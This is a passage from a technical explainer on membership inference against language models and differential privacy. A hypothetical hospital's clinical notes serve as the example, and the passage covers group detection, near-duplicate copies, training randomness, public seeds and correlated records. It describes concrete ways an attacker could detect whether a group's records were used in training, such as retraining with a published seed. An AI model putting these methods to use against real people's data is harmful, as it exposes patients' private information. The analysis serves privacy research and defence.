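The attack detects texts with 64 copies in the training data almost perfectly but barely detects texts with one copy, so a weak result for one copy is a poor predictor of the result for many. The table does not show a true threshold, because detection improves gradually as copies are added and the attack had no reference model.

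The apparent threshold also depends on the measurement. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues found a significant difference in how well the model predicted Wikipedia passages after four copies, but verbatim reproduction began to differ only at 16 copies.

A note's influence also depends on the rest of the training run, so a measurement made with one dataset may not carry over to the next. The same inserted texts left weaker traces when the model trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. The final model did not retain the texts when they were inserted only during the first quarter of training, but it memorised them more when they were inserted only during the last quarter than when the copies were spread over the whole run. The hospital's fine-tuning comes at the end of training and uses a small dataset, which probably makes its notes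 easier to detect than these pre-training results suggest.

### Near-copies count too

The effects of the clinic's notes can accumulate even if the notes are not identical. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) inserted synthetic 100-token passages into a collection of books and continued training several small models on it. They used a coin flip to decide whether to include each passage, and varied how many exact and altered copies accompanied it.

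On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the study's best attack had an AUC of 0.61 for a passage with one copy and 0.96 for one with ten. When one of the ten copies was exact and the other nine each had 10 of their 100 tokens changed, the AUC was still 0.92. By the study's measure, each of these altered copies contributed about 65 percent as much as an exact one, and a copy with half of its tokens changed contributed 19 percent as much.

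If the same ratio held for the clinic, a passage in one note, with slightly altered versions in eleven others, would count as about eight exact copies. Paraphrases written by language models contributed only 13 to 34 percent as much as exact copies, and contributed more when they kept more of the original words, so shared wording matters more than shared meaning. Twelve notes written from one template may therefore reinforce one another more than twelve independently written notes about the same disease.

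Trainers often remove duplicates before training, and Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that this reduced how much training data a model reproduced. They compared two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on a web dataset and the other on a deduplicated version of it. In a million generated samples, the first reproduced about 1.43 million distinct 400-character passages from its training data and the second about 68,000, roughly a twentieth as many.

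*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) found no measurable benefit from deduplication in Pythia models. The two tests measured different things, since Maricato's counted email addresses and telephone numbers. A short identifier can recur in otherwise dissimilar documents, so removing long repeated passages might not remove many of its copies.

Near-copies also remain after the usual removal of duplicates. Shilov and colleagues examined sequences that appeared about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a public training dataset whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They estimated that removing every exact 50-token match would still leave an average of 2,500 near-copies of each sequence within an edit distance of 20.

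Deduplication does not give the hospital an epsilon either. It may delete eleven copies of one note, but it leaves a group of twelve different notes from the clinic intact. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel still recommend deduplication, even for models trained with differential privacy, because a guarantee for single records allows duplicates to have a large combined effect.

### A limit that holds for any training algorithm

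One part of the argument from single records to groups survives without differential privacy. Let Pᵢ(S) be the probability that training on Dᵢ produces a model on which the attacker answers "the clinic's notes were in". The attack's advantage on the whole group is then

P₀(S) − P₁₂(S) = [P₀(S) − P₁(S)] + [P₁(S) − P₂(S)] + … + [P₁₁(S) − P₁₂(S)].

Every intermediate probability is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is exact. Each bracket is the same attack's advantage in telling apart two datasets that differ in one note, so it cannot exceed the advantage of the best possible attack on that pair. The best attack on the group therefore has an advantage no larger than the sum of the best advantages at the twelve steps.

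If no attack has an advantage above 0.02 at any of the twelve steps, no attack on the clinic can have an advantage above 0.24. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) uses the rule that the best attack's accuracy at even odds is one half plus half its advantage. By this rule, the best attack is at most 51 percent accurate for one note and at most 62 percent accurate for all twelve.

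The best possible advantage is the total variation distance between the two distributions of models, and the summed limit follows from the triangle inequality. As with epsilon, replacing a record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, as *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (2022) notes. The limit would therefore rise from 0.24 to 0.48 if the comparison were with a model trained on twelve other notes in place of the clinic's.

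The sum is also correct for the drug sentence. Eleven steps contribute 0 and the step from ten notes to nine contributes 1, so the total is 1, which allows perfect detection.

But the limit is weak against an attacker who keeps false positives rare. An advantage of at most 0.24 allows a true-positive rate of 25 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, while the group-privacy lemma with ε = 0.1 allows only 3.3 percent. The limit on advantage also allows an attack that detects the clinic 24 percent of the time with no false positives. Dong and colleagues call total variation a "rough constraint" on the two error rates for this reason.

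To use the sum, the hospital needs a proven limit at every step. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes such a guarantee, total-variation privacy, which limits the best attack's advantage for all neighbouring datasets. Noise can provide it. Ertan and van Dijk study a version of DP-SGD that assigns each record to one random step per pass through the data. With M steps per pass, E passes and noise multiplier σ, they prove that the advantage on one record is at most

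½ · √((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1).

For one pass of 100 steps with σ = 2.6, the formula gives a bound of 0.02. This bound holds for every dataset, so the hospital could multiply it by twelve. As σ falls towards zero, the expression grows without limit and soon exceeds 1, the largest advantage any attack can have. Ordinary training adds no noise, so the formula gives no bound for it.

### Why published attack scores do not fit into the sum

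A hospital without a proof would be using the wrong quantity, for several reasons, if it scaled up the AUC of a published attack on single documents. With an AUC of 0.51, for example, it might double the distance from 0.5, call the result an advantage of 0.02 and multiply by twelve.

The published score measures one attack, but the sum requires the score of the best possible attack. Ertan and van Dijk found that on a simple linear model, the optimal attack nearly reached the highest accuracy their theory allows. On a larger image classifier, the accuracy of their attacks was close to that of guessing. The theoretical limit applies to both models, so the weak result on the larger one may reflect the attacks' limitations as much as the model's privacy.

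An AUC also averages over false-positive rates and documents. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel tested detection methods on passages that their model generated and that appeared once in its training data. The AUC was close to chance, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the best method still flagged 10 percent of these passages, an advantage of about 0.1.

Maricato found a similar gap. In a test on the Pile, scores based on generated text added no significant information to a classifier that never used the model. But when prompted with the text just before an email address or telephone number, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced the exact identifier for 83 of 500 documents, not counting identifiers it also produced after an unrelated prompt. If one of the clinic's notes is as exposed as those 83 documents, an average over thousands of others will not show it.

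Most published scores also come from a single trained model, whereas the sum requires repeated runs on fixed datasets. Even a researcher who retrains with and without one document usually measures only the effect of removing the first document from the full dataset, which can reveal very little. In the table of generated sentences, removing the first copy had an effect of 0.2 percentage points. Multiplying that by twelve gives a predicted advantage of about 0.025, but the actual advantage was above 0.99.

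The hospital could in principle estimate every term by training on all thirteen datasets from D₀ to D₁₂. To measure an advantage with a standard error of 0.01, it might need about 5,000 runs on each dataset, or 65,000 fine-tuned models in total. The result would still apply only to the attack the hospital had tried.

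## What training randomness hides and what it does not

Ordinary training involves randomness even when nobody adds noise, and the variation between runs may already mask the clinic's notes. However, the group-privacy lemma applies only if this variation is large enough to mask every possible note and the attacker cannot reproduce it.

### Four sources of chance

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights. The trainer then shuffles the records into batches and may use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step. A seed normally fixes all these choices, and *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) uses a single seed to represent initial weights, shuffling and batching. The hardware adds variation that the seed does not control, because processors can add the same numbers in different orders and so round them differently. Thousands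 of training steps can magnify the difference.

Fine-tuning involves less hidden randomness than training from scratch. The hospital starts from a public model, so anyone can look up the initial weights. Some developers also train without dropout, as the Allen Institute did for OLMo 2. The main remaining source of randomness is then the order of the notes.

The noise in DP-SGD is deliberately different from ordinary training randomness. *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that the size of this noise depends on how much one record can change the result, that each coordinate gets an independent draw, and that nobody can predict the output from the data alone.

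| Source of randomness | Scaled to one record's largest influence | Present in every direction | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | No | Yes, when training starts from scratch | Only if the seed is |
| Data order | No | No | Only if the seed is |
| Dropout | No | Not necessarily | Only if the seed is |
| Hardware | No | Unknown | Partly, but an attacker can use similar machines |
| DP-SGD noise | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the trainer keeps it so |

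Some notes have far more influence than others, and shuffling does not add more noise for those notes. DP-SGD avoids this problem by clipping each note's gradient, which limits the note's influence on each training step.

The problem with direction is easiest to see in a single group of weights. Suppose the name of an experimental drug is one token, and only the clinic's notes contain it. Many language models store a separate list of input weights for each token, and a batch without the token produces no gradient for that list. Training on the hospital's other 99,988 notes, in any order, therefore changes those weights only by a routine shrinkage that anyone can calculate. If the weights differ from their public starting values by anything other than this shrinkage, the clinic's notes were in the training data. DP-SGD would have added noise to these weights at every step, with or without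 the clinic's notes, so a change in them would not prove that the notes were included.

### How a large seed effect can go with a large epsilon

In *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Hyland and Tople (2019) tested whether the randomness in ordinary training provides a useful epsilon by itself. They trained logistic regression models and small neural networks on four datasets, with roughly 10,000 to 26,000 runs for each combination of model and dataset. Some runs differed only in the seed and others only in one training record. Changing the seed almost always moved the weights further than changing a record did.

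They then treated training as if it added Gaussian noise to a fixed set of weights and estimated the epsilon that this noise would provide:

ε = √(2 · ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ/σ.

Here Δ is the largest distance one record moved the weights in any comparison with the same seed, and σ is the standard deviation of a single weight across seeds. For the neural networks, epsilon was between 43 and 87, which is far too large to protect anyone.

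The two findings are compatible because they use different measures of noise. The network for one of the image datasets had 521 weights, with σ = 0.44. The distance between two runs combines the variation in all 521 weights, so two seeds should typically end up about 0.44 · √(2 · 521), or 14, apart. No single record moved the weights by more than 4.8. But a record moves them in one direction, and an attacker who knows that direction can ignore the variation in all the others. The noise along that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.44, so an effect of 4.8 is about 11 standard deviations.

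That is the worst case they found, and most records had much smaller effects. A few pairs of datasets produced the highest values, possibly because the record that differed appeared early in training. A typical record may therefore be well hidden while a few are almost fully exposed, and differential privacy has to cover those few as well.

The estimates also depend on Hyland and Tople's assumption that the noise is normally distributed, independent between weights and equally large in each. They tested the weights one at a time and found that most were consistent with a normal distribution, but this does not establish that the weights are jointly normal. Using a single σ for the whole model also hides any direction with little noise, such as the input weights for the drug's name. The formula is valid only for an epsilon below 1, so Hyland and Tople treat larger values as a rough comparison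 of a record's influence with the noise. They state that their results are not a privacy guarantee.

Logistic regression did better, with an epsilon between 1.25 and 4.22 based on the measured influence of a record. Even the best of these results gives a group little protection. On a dataset of forest types, one record moved the weights by at most 0.020, and σ was 0.114, so μ is about 0.18. If the Gaussian assumption holds, an attack with a 1 percent false-positive rate can detect that record at most 1.6 percent of the time. If twelve such records all push the weights in the same direction, μ is 2.1, and the same attack can detect them 41 percent of the time.

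Hyland and Tople proposed counting the natural variation towards the noise that a private algorithm needs and adding only the rest. For logistic regression at ε = 1, this recovered between 0.03 and 36 percent of the accuracy lost to privacy, depending on the dataset and on how they estimated a record's influence. They did not try it on the neural networks, because the noise those required tended to make the models useless.

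Training the networks for longer did not hide the influence of single records any better either. The variation between seeds grew, but the largest influence of a single record grew faster.

### An attacker who does not know the other records

The case for ordinary training is stronger if the attacker knows less. In *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023) consider an attacker who knows only what kind of data the model was trained on and tries to tell whether a record from the same population was in the training set.

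For one training step, they prove that such an attacker faces a limit even if the trainer neither clips gradients nor adds noise. The step uses the average gradient of n records. The attacker can compute the suspected record's gradient but does not know the other n − 1, so their sum acts as noise. For a large batch, the central limit theorem makes the sum approximately normal, and detecting the record becomes about as hard as telling apart two normal distributions whose centres are

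μ ≈ √(K/n)

standard deviations apart. K measures how unusual the record's gradient is compared with others, and for a typical record it is about equal to d, the number of weights in training.

The randomness in this result comes from other people's records in the batch, so making the seed public does not change the result for a single step. For a whole run, the result also relies on the attacker not knowing which batches contained the record.

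Training randomness can meaningfully protect records when the model is small. With 650 trainable weights and a batch of 1,000 records, μ is about 0.81, so an attacker with a 1 percent false-positive rate can detect a typical record from one training step at most 6 percent of the time. Leemann and colleagues fine-tuned a model of this size on an image dataset and calculated that any guarantee weaker than μ = 0.86 required no added noise.

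For a language model, the same formula guarantees almost no privacy. With a billion weights and a batch of 1,000, μ is about 1,000. Even if the hospital trained only a million weights, μ would be about 32. These figures are upper limits, and actual attacks may be much less effective. The experiments covered models with at most 2,580 trainable weights.

The clinic's notes also fit the theorem's assumptions poorly. Notes about a rare disease probably have unusual gradients, and a record with four times the typical K has twice the μ. The theorem covers a single, independently drawn record, but the clinic's notes come as a set. Like the guarantee of Lowy and colleagues, the protection also depends on what the attacker knows, so it is stronger against the insurer than against the employee who has the other 99,988 notes.

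### Verdicts that change from run to run

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied single documents on a much larger scale. They trained over 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. Each attack used 128 reference models, about half of which had been trained on any given document.

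In typical training, where the model sees each document once, the AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. Even the documents that the attack rated most likely to be members were often non-members. For a model with 140 million parameters, 713 of the top 1,000 were members.

The verdicts were also unstable. For each document, Hayes and colleagues measured the probability that the attack would correctly call it a member, using about 64 target models that had all trained on it. The probability averaged 0.543, with an average standard deviation of 0.143. If the variation is roughly normal, the probability for an average document falls below 0.5 in nearly four runs out of ten, which flips the verdict to "non-member". *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, a later version of the work,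 adds that many of these decisions are statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip.

The figure of 0.143 does not isolate the effect of the seed, because the 64 models were trained on different random halves of the same collection. Each document was therefore trained alongside different documents from run to run. In another experiment, Hayes and colleagues repeated the attack 16 times for each model size with different seeds. Detection rates varied most for the larger models and at the lowest false-positive rates.

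Unstable verdicts soon stop protecting a document if the model trains on it repeatedly. For a 140-million-parameter model trained on about 524,000 documents, the AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two, and close to 1 after thirteen. The hospital has only 100,000 notes and might well make several passes, so single-pass results could lead it to underestimate the risk.

Part of the instability can come from the attack itself, because training its reference models may involve random choices. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* rebuilds the same attack with several seeds and counts the members that at least one version finds (coverage) and those that every version finds (stability). An attacker can also use several seeds and combine the results. The randomness in the hospital's training run is harder to remove, because the attacker has only one released model.

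### How much the seed hides from a group test

The OLMo 2 experiment measures the seed's effect more directly. Using a reference model trained with another seed raised the number of pairs needed for a group test only from 13 to 14. The Allen Institute trained that model in a second run, from the same starting weights and on the same data in a different order. When Banaei and colleagues used it to test single documents, the AUC was 0.745, so the attack kept 92 percent of its advantage over guessing.

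The seed made little difference because it added little noise. On documents that neither run had trained on, the average log-probability per token differed between the two seeds by 0.0001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. A pair has two documents, so seed noise contributes a variance of 2 · 0.0075², about 12 percent of the total variance of the differences between pairs (standard deviation 0.0309). A larger part of the variance came from the experiment itself, because inserting thousands of documents at once also shifted the scores of unseen documents unevenly.

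These results are consistent with the unstable verdicts. Most documents seen once score near the threshold, where a small change can flip the verdict. The models in the study by Hayes and colleagues also differed in about half of their training data, while the two OLMo 2 runs used the same data.

If the hospital employee trained a reference model on the other 99,988 notes, it would differ from the released model only because of the clinic's twelve notes and the random choices in each run. If the OLMo 2 figures carried over, training on a note would raise that note's score by 0.022, about three times the seed noise's standard deviation of 0.0075. This rough estimate suggests that the employee might be able to detect even a single note despite the seed noise, but it assumes that every note's score rises by the average amount and that fine-tuning is as stable as that training stage.

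### Noise that averages out and noise that does not

Seed noise hides a group even less well, because averaging over the group's documents shrinks any part of the noise that varies between documents. Over 13 pairs of documents in the OLMo 2 experiment, the seed's contribution would have a standard deviation of 0.0075 · √(2/13), or about 0.003, compared with a training effect of 0.022.

But a seed might also move all of the clinic's letters up or down together, and averaging does not remove a shared shift, as in the earlier case of an unusual writing style. With a standard deviation of τ for the shared shift and ν for the noise in each letter, the average over k letters has a standard deviation of

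√(τ² + ν²/k).

Only the second term shrinks as k grows. With ν = 0.03 and τ = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.013 for twelve letters and 0.0104 for a hundred. It never falls below 0.01, so a training effect of 0.02 can never exceed two standard deviations, however many letters the attacker has.

Shared noise would therefore protect a group much better than separate noise, and ordinary training might produce some shared noise. For example, one run might predict the vocabulary of the rare disease slightly better than another. The order of the data could also create shared noise if the hospital shuffles whole files instead of single notes and the clinic's notes are all in one file. The seed then determines whether the model sees all twelve notes early in training or all of them late.

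Comparing the letters with similar non-members would again remove much of any shared shift. The OLMo 2 comparison also shows little sign of such shifts, since the average difference between seeds was close to zero. But that average covers several kinds of text and could hide opposite shifts in small groups.

DP-SGD limits how well an attacker can detect the group, however the attacker combines the scores, so the limit does not depend on which kind of noise the seed produces.

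### Early and late documents

A model partly forgets its early training data, so the first records might be protected because of their position. Banaei and colleagues tested this by scoring their documents at 24 training checkpoints. A document's score stayed level until the model trained on it, then jumped and later declined.

For documents from the first 4,000 of the run's 23,852 updates, 21 percent of the peak effect remained at the end of training, compared with 82 percent for documents from after update 20,000. These are upper bounds, because the first checkpoint came an average of 495 updates after the document and would have missed the true peak.

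Yet early documents were about as easy to detect in the finished model as late ones. The learning rate fell steadily to zero during the run, so early documents had a larger peak effect, 0.084 compared with 0.022 for late ones. Multiplying each peak by the share that remained at the end of training gives about 0.018 in both cases.

The balance depends on the learning-rate schedule. In the models Hayes and colleagues trained, documents from late in the run tended to be easier to detect, perhaps partly because the learning rate ended at a tenth of its peak instead of at zero. A hospital that placed the clinic's notes first, hoping the model would forget them, could not know how much protection this gave without measuring it.

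Forgetting also does not protect against an attacker who has the intermediate checkpoints. The trace of an early document was more than four times as strong soon after the model trained on it as at the end of the run. The researchers could measure forgetting only because the Allen Institute publishes such checkpoints for OLMo 2.

### When the seed is public

Hyland and Tople assume an attacker who knows the model, its weights and the details of training, but not the seed. Open projects often publish the seed too. OLMo 2's training program shuffled about 12.6 million chunks of text once, using a standard random-number generator and the seed 42. Banaei and colleagues rebuilt the exact order from the published configuration. Because the starting weights were public and training used no dropout, the only remaining source of variation was differences in hardware and software.

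If a training run is fully reproducible, each dataset produces exactly one model, and the probabilities in the definition of differential privacy are all 0 or 1. The employee with the other 99,988 notes could retrain on them once with the published seed and compare the weights with the released model's. The weights would match if the clinic's notes were not in the training data and differ if they were, so the employee could find out without having copies of the clinic's notes.

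In practice the match may not be exact. Banaei and colleagues used 16 processors, while the Allen Institute had used 256, and they used different software for some calculations. They could not fully separate the effects of these differences from those of the inserted documents. But the size of hardware variation is not guaranteed, and an attacker with similar machines can reduce it.

A public seed can even make the group easier to detect. With the same seed, a program usually shuffles 100,000 notes into a completely different order than it does 99,988. Including the clinic's notes therefore changes almost every batch and moves the weights about as far as a new seed would. This variation could mask the clinic while the seed is secret, but once the seed is public, it helps the employee tell whether the clinic's notes were included.

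Withholding the seed is a weak defence if the seed is easy to guess. Banaei and colleagues used 42, 1 and 111 for the successive stages of their runs, and an attacker could try common choices like these first, with one training run for each guess. The seed must also stay secret in DP-SGD, because an attacker who knew it could reproduce the noise and subtract it.

### One released model

A detection rate describes many possible training runs, but the hospital releases only one model. Suppose that with ordinary training on all 100,000 notes, one seed in twenty produces a model that completes the clinic's drug sentence, and that no seed does so without the clinic's notes. Across seeds, an attack that looks for the sentence has a true-positive rate of only 5 percent. But if the hospital releases a model that completes the sentence, anyone who sees the completion can be certain that the clinic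 contributed.

A pure guarantee of ε = 0.1 for each note rules out such a model. A positive delta allows exceptions, but the trainer chooses in advance how rare they must be. In ordinary training, a low average across seeds sets no such limit on the model that people download.

Training randomness also protects a document less if the trainer releases several models. The Allen Institute published runs of the same OLMo 2 stage with three different seeds, and an attacker can average a document's score across all three. If the seeds add independent noise, the average has about 58 percent as much noise as a single run. With differential privacy, the trainer can track the privacy loss from each release. *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy* restates the basic rule that the epsilons of successive releases add up. Three models with ε = 0.1 for each note therefore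 have a total ε of 0.3 per note, or 3.6 for the clinic's twelve notes. That total allows the insurer's odds to rise by a factor of up to 37, compared with 3.3 for a single model.

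## Groups whose records resemble other people's data

The group-privacy lemma compares two training runs that differ only in the clinic's twelve notes. Some of the notes that are in both runs may also contain information about the clinic's patients. Suppose the emergency department has written 30 notes about the same twelve people, each naming the rare disease. If the hospital leaves out the clinic's notes, the model still trains on those 30.

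At ε = 0.1 for each note, the lemma limits the effect of the clinic's notes to a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3. But the patients' exposure depends on all 42 notes, for which the limit is e^4.2, or about 67. The hospital can correct for this by treating all 42 as one group, provided it can find them. The notes of a patient's sister who carries the same gene, or of a stranger with the same disease, also contain information about the group, but the hospital can't include them because they belong to other people.

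### Attacks that recognise a population

Most evaluations of membership inference randomly split one dataset into members and non-members, so the two sets are alike on average. But real training data often comes from one place, so members can resemble one another more than they resemble non-members. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) tested this case in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*.

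For independently drawn records, they prove that an (ε, δ) guarantee limits an attack's advantage to

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1),

which is about 0.46 at ε = 1. Their alternative set-up involves several hospitals with different kinds of patients. The trainer picks one hospital at random and trains a model on n of its patients, while the non-members come from the other hospitals. The attacker knows what each hospital's patients are like but does not know which hospital supplied the data.

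In the extreme case, all patients of a hospital have identical records. Picking a different hospital then changes all n records, so differential privacy limits the change in the probability of any output only to a factor of e^(nε). This is the group-privacy lemma with k = n, and the bound is too loose to be useful for any realistic n.

Humphries and colleagues then attacked small neural networks trained with differential privacy. They used a clustering algorithm to divide census records into two dissimilar sets, trained on 10,000 people from one set, and took 10,000 non-members from the other. At ε = 1 and above, standard attacks achieved an advantage close to 1, even though the attacker knew nothing about the clusters.

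Less artificial splits had smaller effects. On heart-disease data from four hospitals, with 123 to 303 patients each, the attack did clearly better when all members came from one hospital than when the researchers shuffled the four datasets together. Even on the shuffled data, the attack slightly exceeded the theoretical limit. Humphries and colleagues suspect this is because their proof allows the same record to be drawn twice, which matters in small datasets. On a much larger set of Texas hospital records, training on a single health region increased the attack's advantage only modestly.

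Dependence between records can also mislead an attacker. When the training data contained only women and ε was 0.01, the attack did about as well as it did against a model trained on balanced data without privacy protection. When the training data contained mostly or only men, the attack's advantage could fall below zero. The model still predicted women's incomes better than men's, and the attack classified records as members when the model predicted them well, so it misclassified women who were not in the training data.

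These attacks probably identify a kind of person more than a particular record. In the gender experiment, the model was about as accurate on new people from the same biased population as on the people it had trained on. An attack that relies on how well the model fits someone would therefore flag many of the new people too. Being flagged is poor evidence that a person's record was in the training data, but it can still harm someone who wants to keep secret which hospital they attended.

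### Changing a record or learning its contents

Humphries and colleagues note that their results do not contradict differential privacy. Earlier papers had made the stronger claim that the definition depends on an unstated assumption that records are independent. In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019) answered that the definition needs no such assumption when read as a limit on a record's causal effect.

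In their main example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Suppose for simplicity that Byron always has the same status as his mother, and that the survey publishes a noisy count of positive answers. If Ada's answer is positive, so is Byron's, and the expected count is two higher than if both were negative. The probability of a published result can therefore differ by a factor of e^(2ε). If Ada changes only her own answer, the limit is e^ε.

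The notation of causal inference separates the two cases. Let D₁ be the answer on Ada's form and O the published result. Pr[O = o | D₁ = d] is the probability of a result o among surveys in which Ada's answer happens to be d. Pr[O = o | do(D₁ = d)] is the probability if someone sets her answer to d and leaves everyone else's alone. Differential privacy implies that

Pr[O = o | do(D₁ = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | do(D₁ = d′)]

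however closely the participants' answers are related. To calculate either probability, one averages over all the answers that the other participants might have given. Setting Ada's answer leaves the weights in this average unchanged, and each term changes by at most a factor of e^ε, so the whole average does too. Learning Ada's answer, by contrast, shifts the weights towards surveys in which Byron gave the same answer, and the proof no longer works.

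Tschantz and colleagues also prove the converse, that the algorithm is differentially private if the inequality holds for every participant's form and every possible population. However, the limit applies to the form, not the gene. If someone could change Ada's gene before Byron's birth, both forms would change, and the limit would be 2ε.

Both camps agree that the inequality limiting what an observer learns holds if the records are independent, or if the observer already knows all the other records. They disagree about whether a privacy guarantee should also cover inferences made when neither condition holds. The causal reading better describes what the definition promises, but under that reading the guarantee does not cover a patient whose diagnosis an insurer can work out from other people's notes.

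Under the causal reading, adding or removing the clinic's twelve notes has an effect of at most 12ε, even if the hospital's other notes closely resemble them. An observer may still learn more than that from the clinic's decision to take part. Suppose the emergency department releases its 30 notes only when the clinic contributes. For an insurer who knows this, the two possible datasets differ by 42 notes. At ε = 0.1, the insurer's estimate of the probability that the clinic contributed can rise from 1 percent to 40 percent, compared with 3.2 percent if the other notes are the same either way.

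The combined effect of two relatives can be counted in two ways. If Ada and Byron both change their forms, the effect is at most 2ε, by the group-privacy lemma. Tschantz and colleagues also consider adding the effects of the two people's genetic statuses. Ada's status affects both forms and contributes 2ε, and Byron's contributes ε, for a total of 3ε. They find this total more reasonable when two different people each lose privacy, but call the choice underexplored. If the clinic's twelve patients were six mothers and their children, the first method would give 12ε and the second 18ε.

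Withdrawing from the data does not solve the problem either. Tschantz and colleagues discuss a neural network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs. If its makers had trained it with differential privacy, one participant's withdrawal would barely have changed the network, which would still make predictions about that person. Someone worried about such a model would have to persuade other people not to take part. The clinic is in the same position if the hospital's other notes already link the disease to its symptoms.

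### Secrets about a whole population

Pufferfish privacy generalises differential privacy by letting the data holder choose which secrets to protect and which assumptions about the data to allow. For every allowed assumption θ and every chosen pair of secrets s and s′, it requires that

Pr[M(X) ∈ S | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) ∈ S | s′, θ] + δ,

where X is the random dataset. The secret can be a fact about one person, but it can also be a fact about a population, such as whether a disease affects one in 1,000 of the hospital's patients or two in 1,000.

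A fact like that can influence far more records than any group the hospital planned for. In *Sliced Rényi Pufferfish Privacy*, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) analyse such facts by pairing each record in a dataset generated under one secret with a record in a dataset generated under the other. If the records are independent once the secret is fixed, then under the best pairing the two records in each pair differ with probability τ, the total variation distance between the distributions of a single record under the two secrets. For the disease, τ is 0.001 if each record contains only a yes or no.

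Among 100,000 patients, about 100 records would therefore differ, and among ten million, about 10,000 would. A group guarantee for any fixed number of records no longer protects the secret once the dataset is large enough. The hospital could protect every group of twelve, or even every group of 1,000, and still reveal how common the disease is.

A noisy count shows that this is a real leak, not just a gap in the proof. Suppose the hospital publishes the number of patients with the disease and adds Laplace noise of scale 10, which gives ε = 0.1 for each patient. The count should be near 100 if the disease affects one patient in 1,000 and near 200 if it affects two. An observer who guesses the rate by checking whether the published number exceeds 150 is right more than 99 percent of the time. Yet an attacker with a 1 percent false-positive rate could detect a particular group of twelve patients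 at most 3.3 percent of the time.

Differential privacy deliberately allows findings about groups, as in Dwork's example of a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. A hospital may still want to hide such a finding, for instance if a high rate of an inherited disease would stigmatise a small community. It could define that rate as a secret in the Pufferfish privacy framework, but protecting it would also prevent researchers from learning it.

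Zhang and Vorobeychik propose a version of gradient descent that clips each record's gradient, as DP-SGD does, and sets the noise by how many records in a batch could differ between two secrets. With τ = 0.001 and a batch of 1,000, the root mean square of that number is about 1.4. A guarantee that makes no assumptions about the data would have to allow for all 1,000 records differing. They note that such a guarantee is a valid way to protect a whole block of related records, but it can require noise that grows with the size of the block and may make the result useless.

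The improvement depends on the assumptions. The guarantee does not cover the clinic's patients if they are more closely related than any θ on the hospital's list allows. Zhang and Vorobeychik also measure privacy through one-dimensional projections of the output, so the hospital could not compare their epsilon directly with its own.

### Documents that gain without training

Training on one document can also raise a model's score on others like it. Banaei and colleagues measured this in the OLMo 2 experiment by scoring documents that neither their model nor the reference had trained on. ArXiv papers among them gained an average of 0.0421 nats (natural-log units) per token, making their tokens about 4.3 percent more probable. Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and StackExchange posts 0.0066.

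The gain for untrained arXiv papers was larger than the membership effect. Papers that the researchers inserted gained about 0.065 in total, only 0.0232 more than their untrained partners. If the effects simply add, leaving one of those papers out would have removed only about a third of its gain. The fourth premise fails here because most of the change in the paper's score does not depend on its own presence in the data.

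The other inserted papers probably caused the shift, since arXiv accounted for 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens. The cause is less certain than the size of the shift, because the gains among the smaller sources did not follow the number of inserted tokens, and the researchers could not completely rule out a contribution from hardware differences.

An attacker who overlooks the shift will misidentify whose data was used in training. When Banaei and colleagues compared thirteen arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which the model had been trained on, the group test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials.

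Adding documents makes this error worse. Untrained arXiv papers gained 0.0355 more than untrained StackExchange posts, and averaging leaves that difference unchanged while the chance variation around it shrinks. If the difference for one paper and one post has a standard deviation of σ, the test result for k pairs centres on

0.0355 · √k / σ

instead of zero. Suppose σ is 0.03. A test designed for a 5 percent false-positive rate would then wrongly return "in" about 32 percent of the time for one pair, 76 percent for four and over 99 percent for twelve. Square-root growth, which helps an attacker detect a real training effect, here makes the attacker more confident of a false conclusion.

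The insurer could easily make this mistake if the clinic refused to contribute but the hospital trained its model on several hundred notes from other clinics that treat the same disease. The clinic's twelve letters might then score well above ordinary outpatient letters, and the insurer would conclude that the hospital had used them. Comparing the twelve letters with letters from similar clinics instead would remove much of the error.

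The insurer might still be right about the diagnosis. If the letters score highly because they resemble notes about the disease, the insurer can learn something about the patients from the score even though their letters were never in the training data. User inference, which starts from other texts by the same person, also relies on resemblance, but that person's own records are in the training data. In the insurer's case, the evidence comes entirely from other people's records, so the clinic could not have prevented the inference by withholding its own.

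### Some groups are easier to detect than others

Differential privacy sets the same limit on privacy risk for every record, but the actual risk below that limit can vary between groups. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, measured this variation for image classifiers and models trained on tables of personal data. Their measure, "group privacy risk", is the average advantage of attacks on single records within a group, such as women in a census dataset. It is unrelated to the group-privacy lemma, and the attacks don't try to detect whether the whole group was in the training data.

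To estimate the risk, they flipped a coin for each record and trained one model on the records whose coins came up heads and another on the rest. They repeated this until they had 400 models, then chose a separate attack threshold for each record. The table shows the gap in advantage between the most and least exposed groups, in percentage points. Both private methods use ε = 10.

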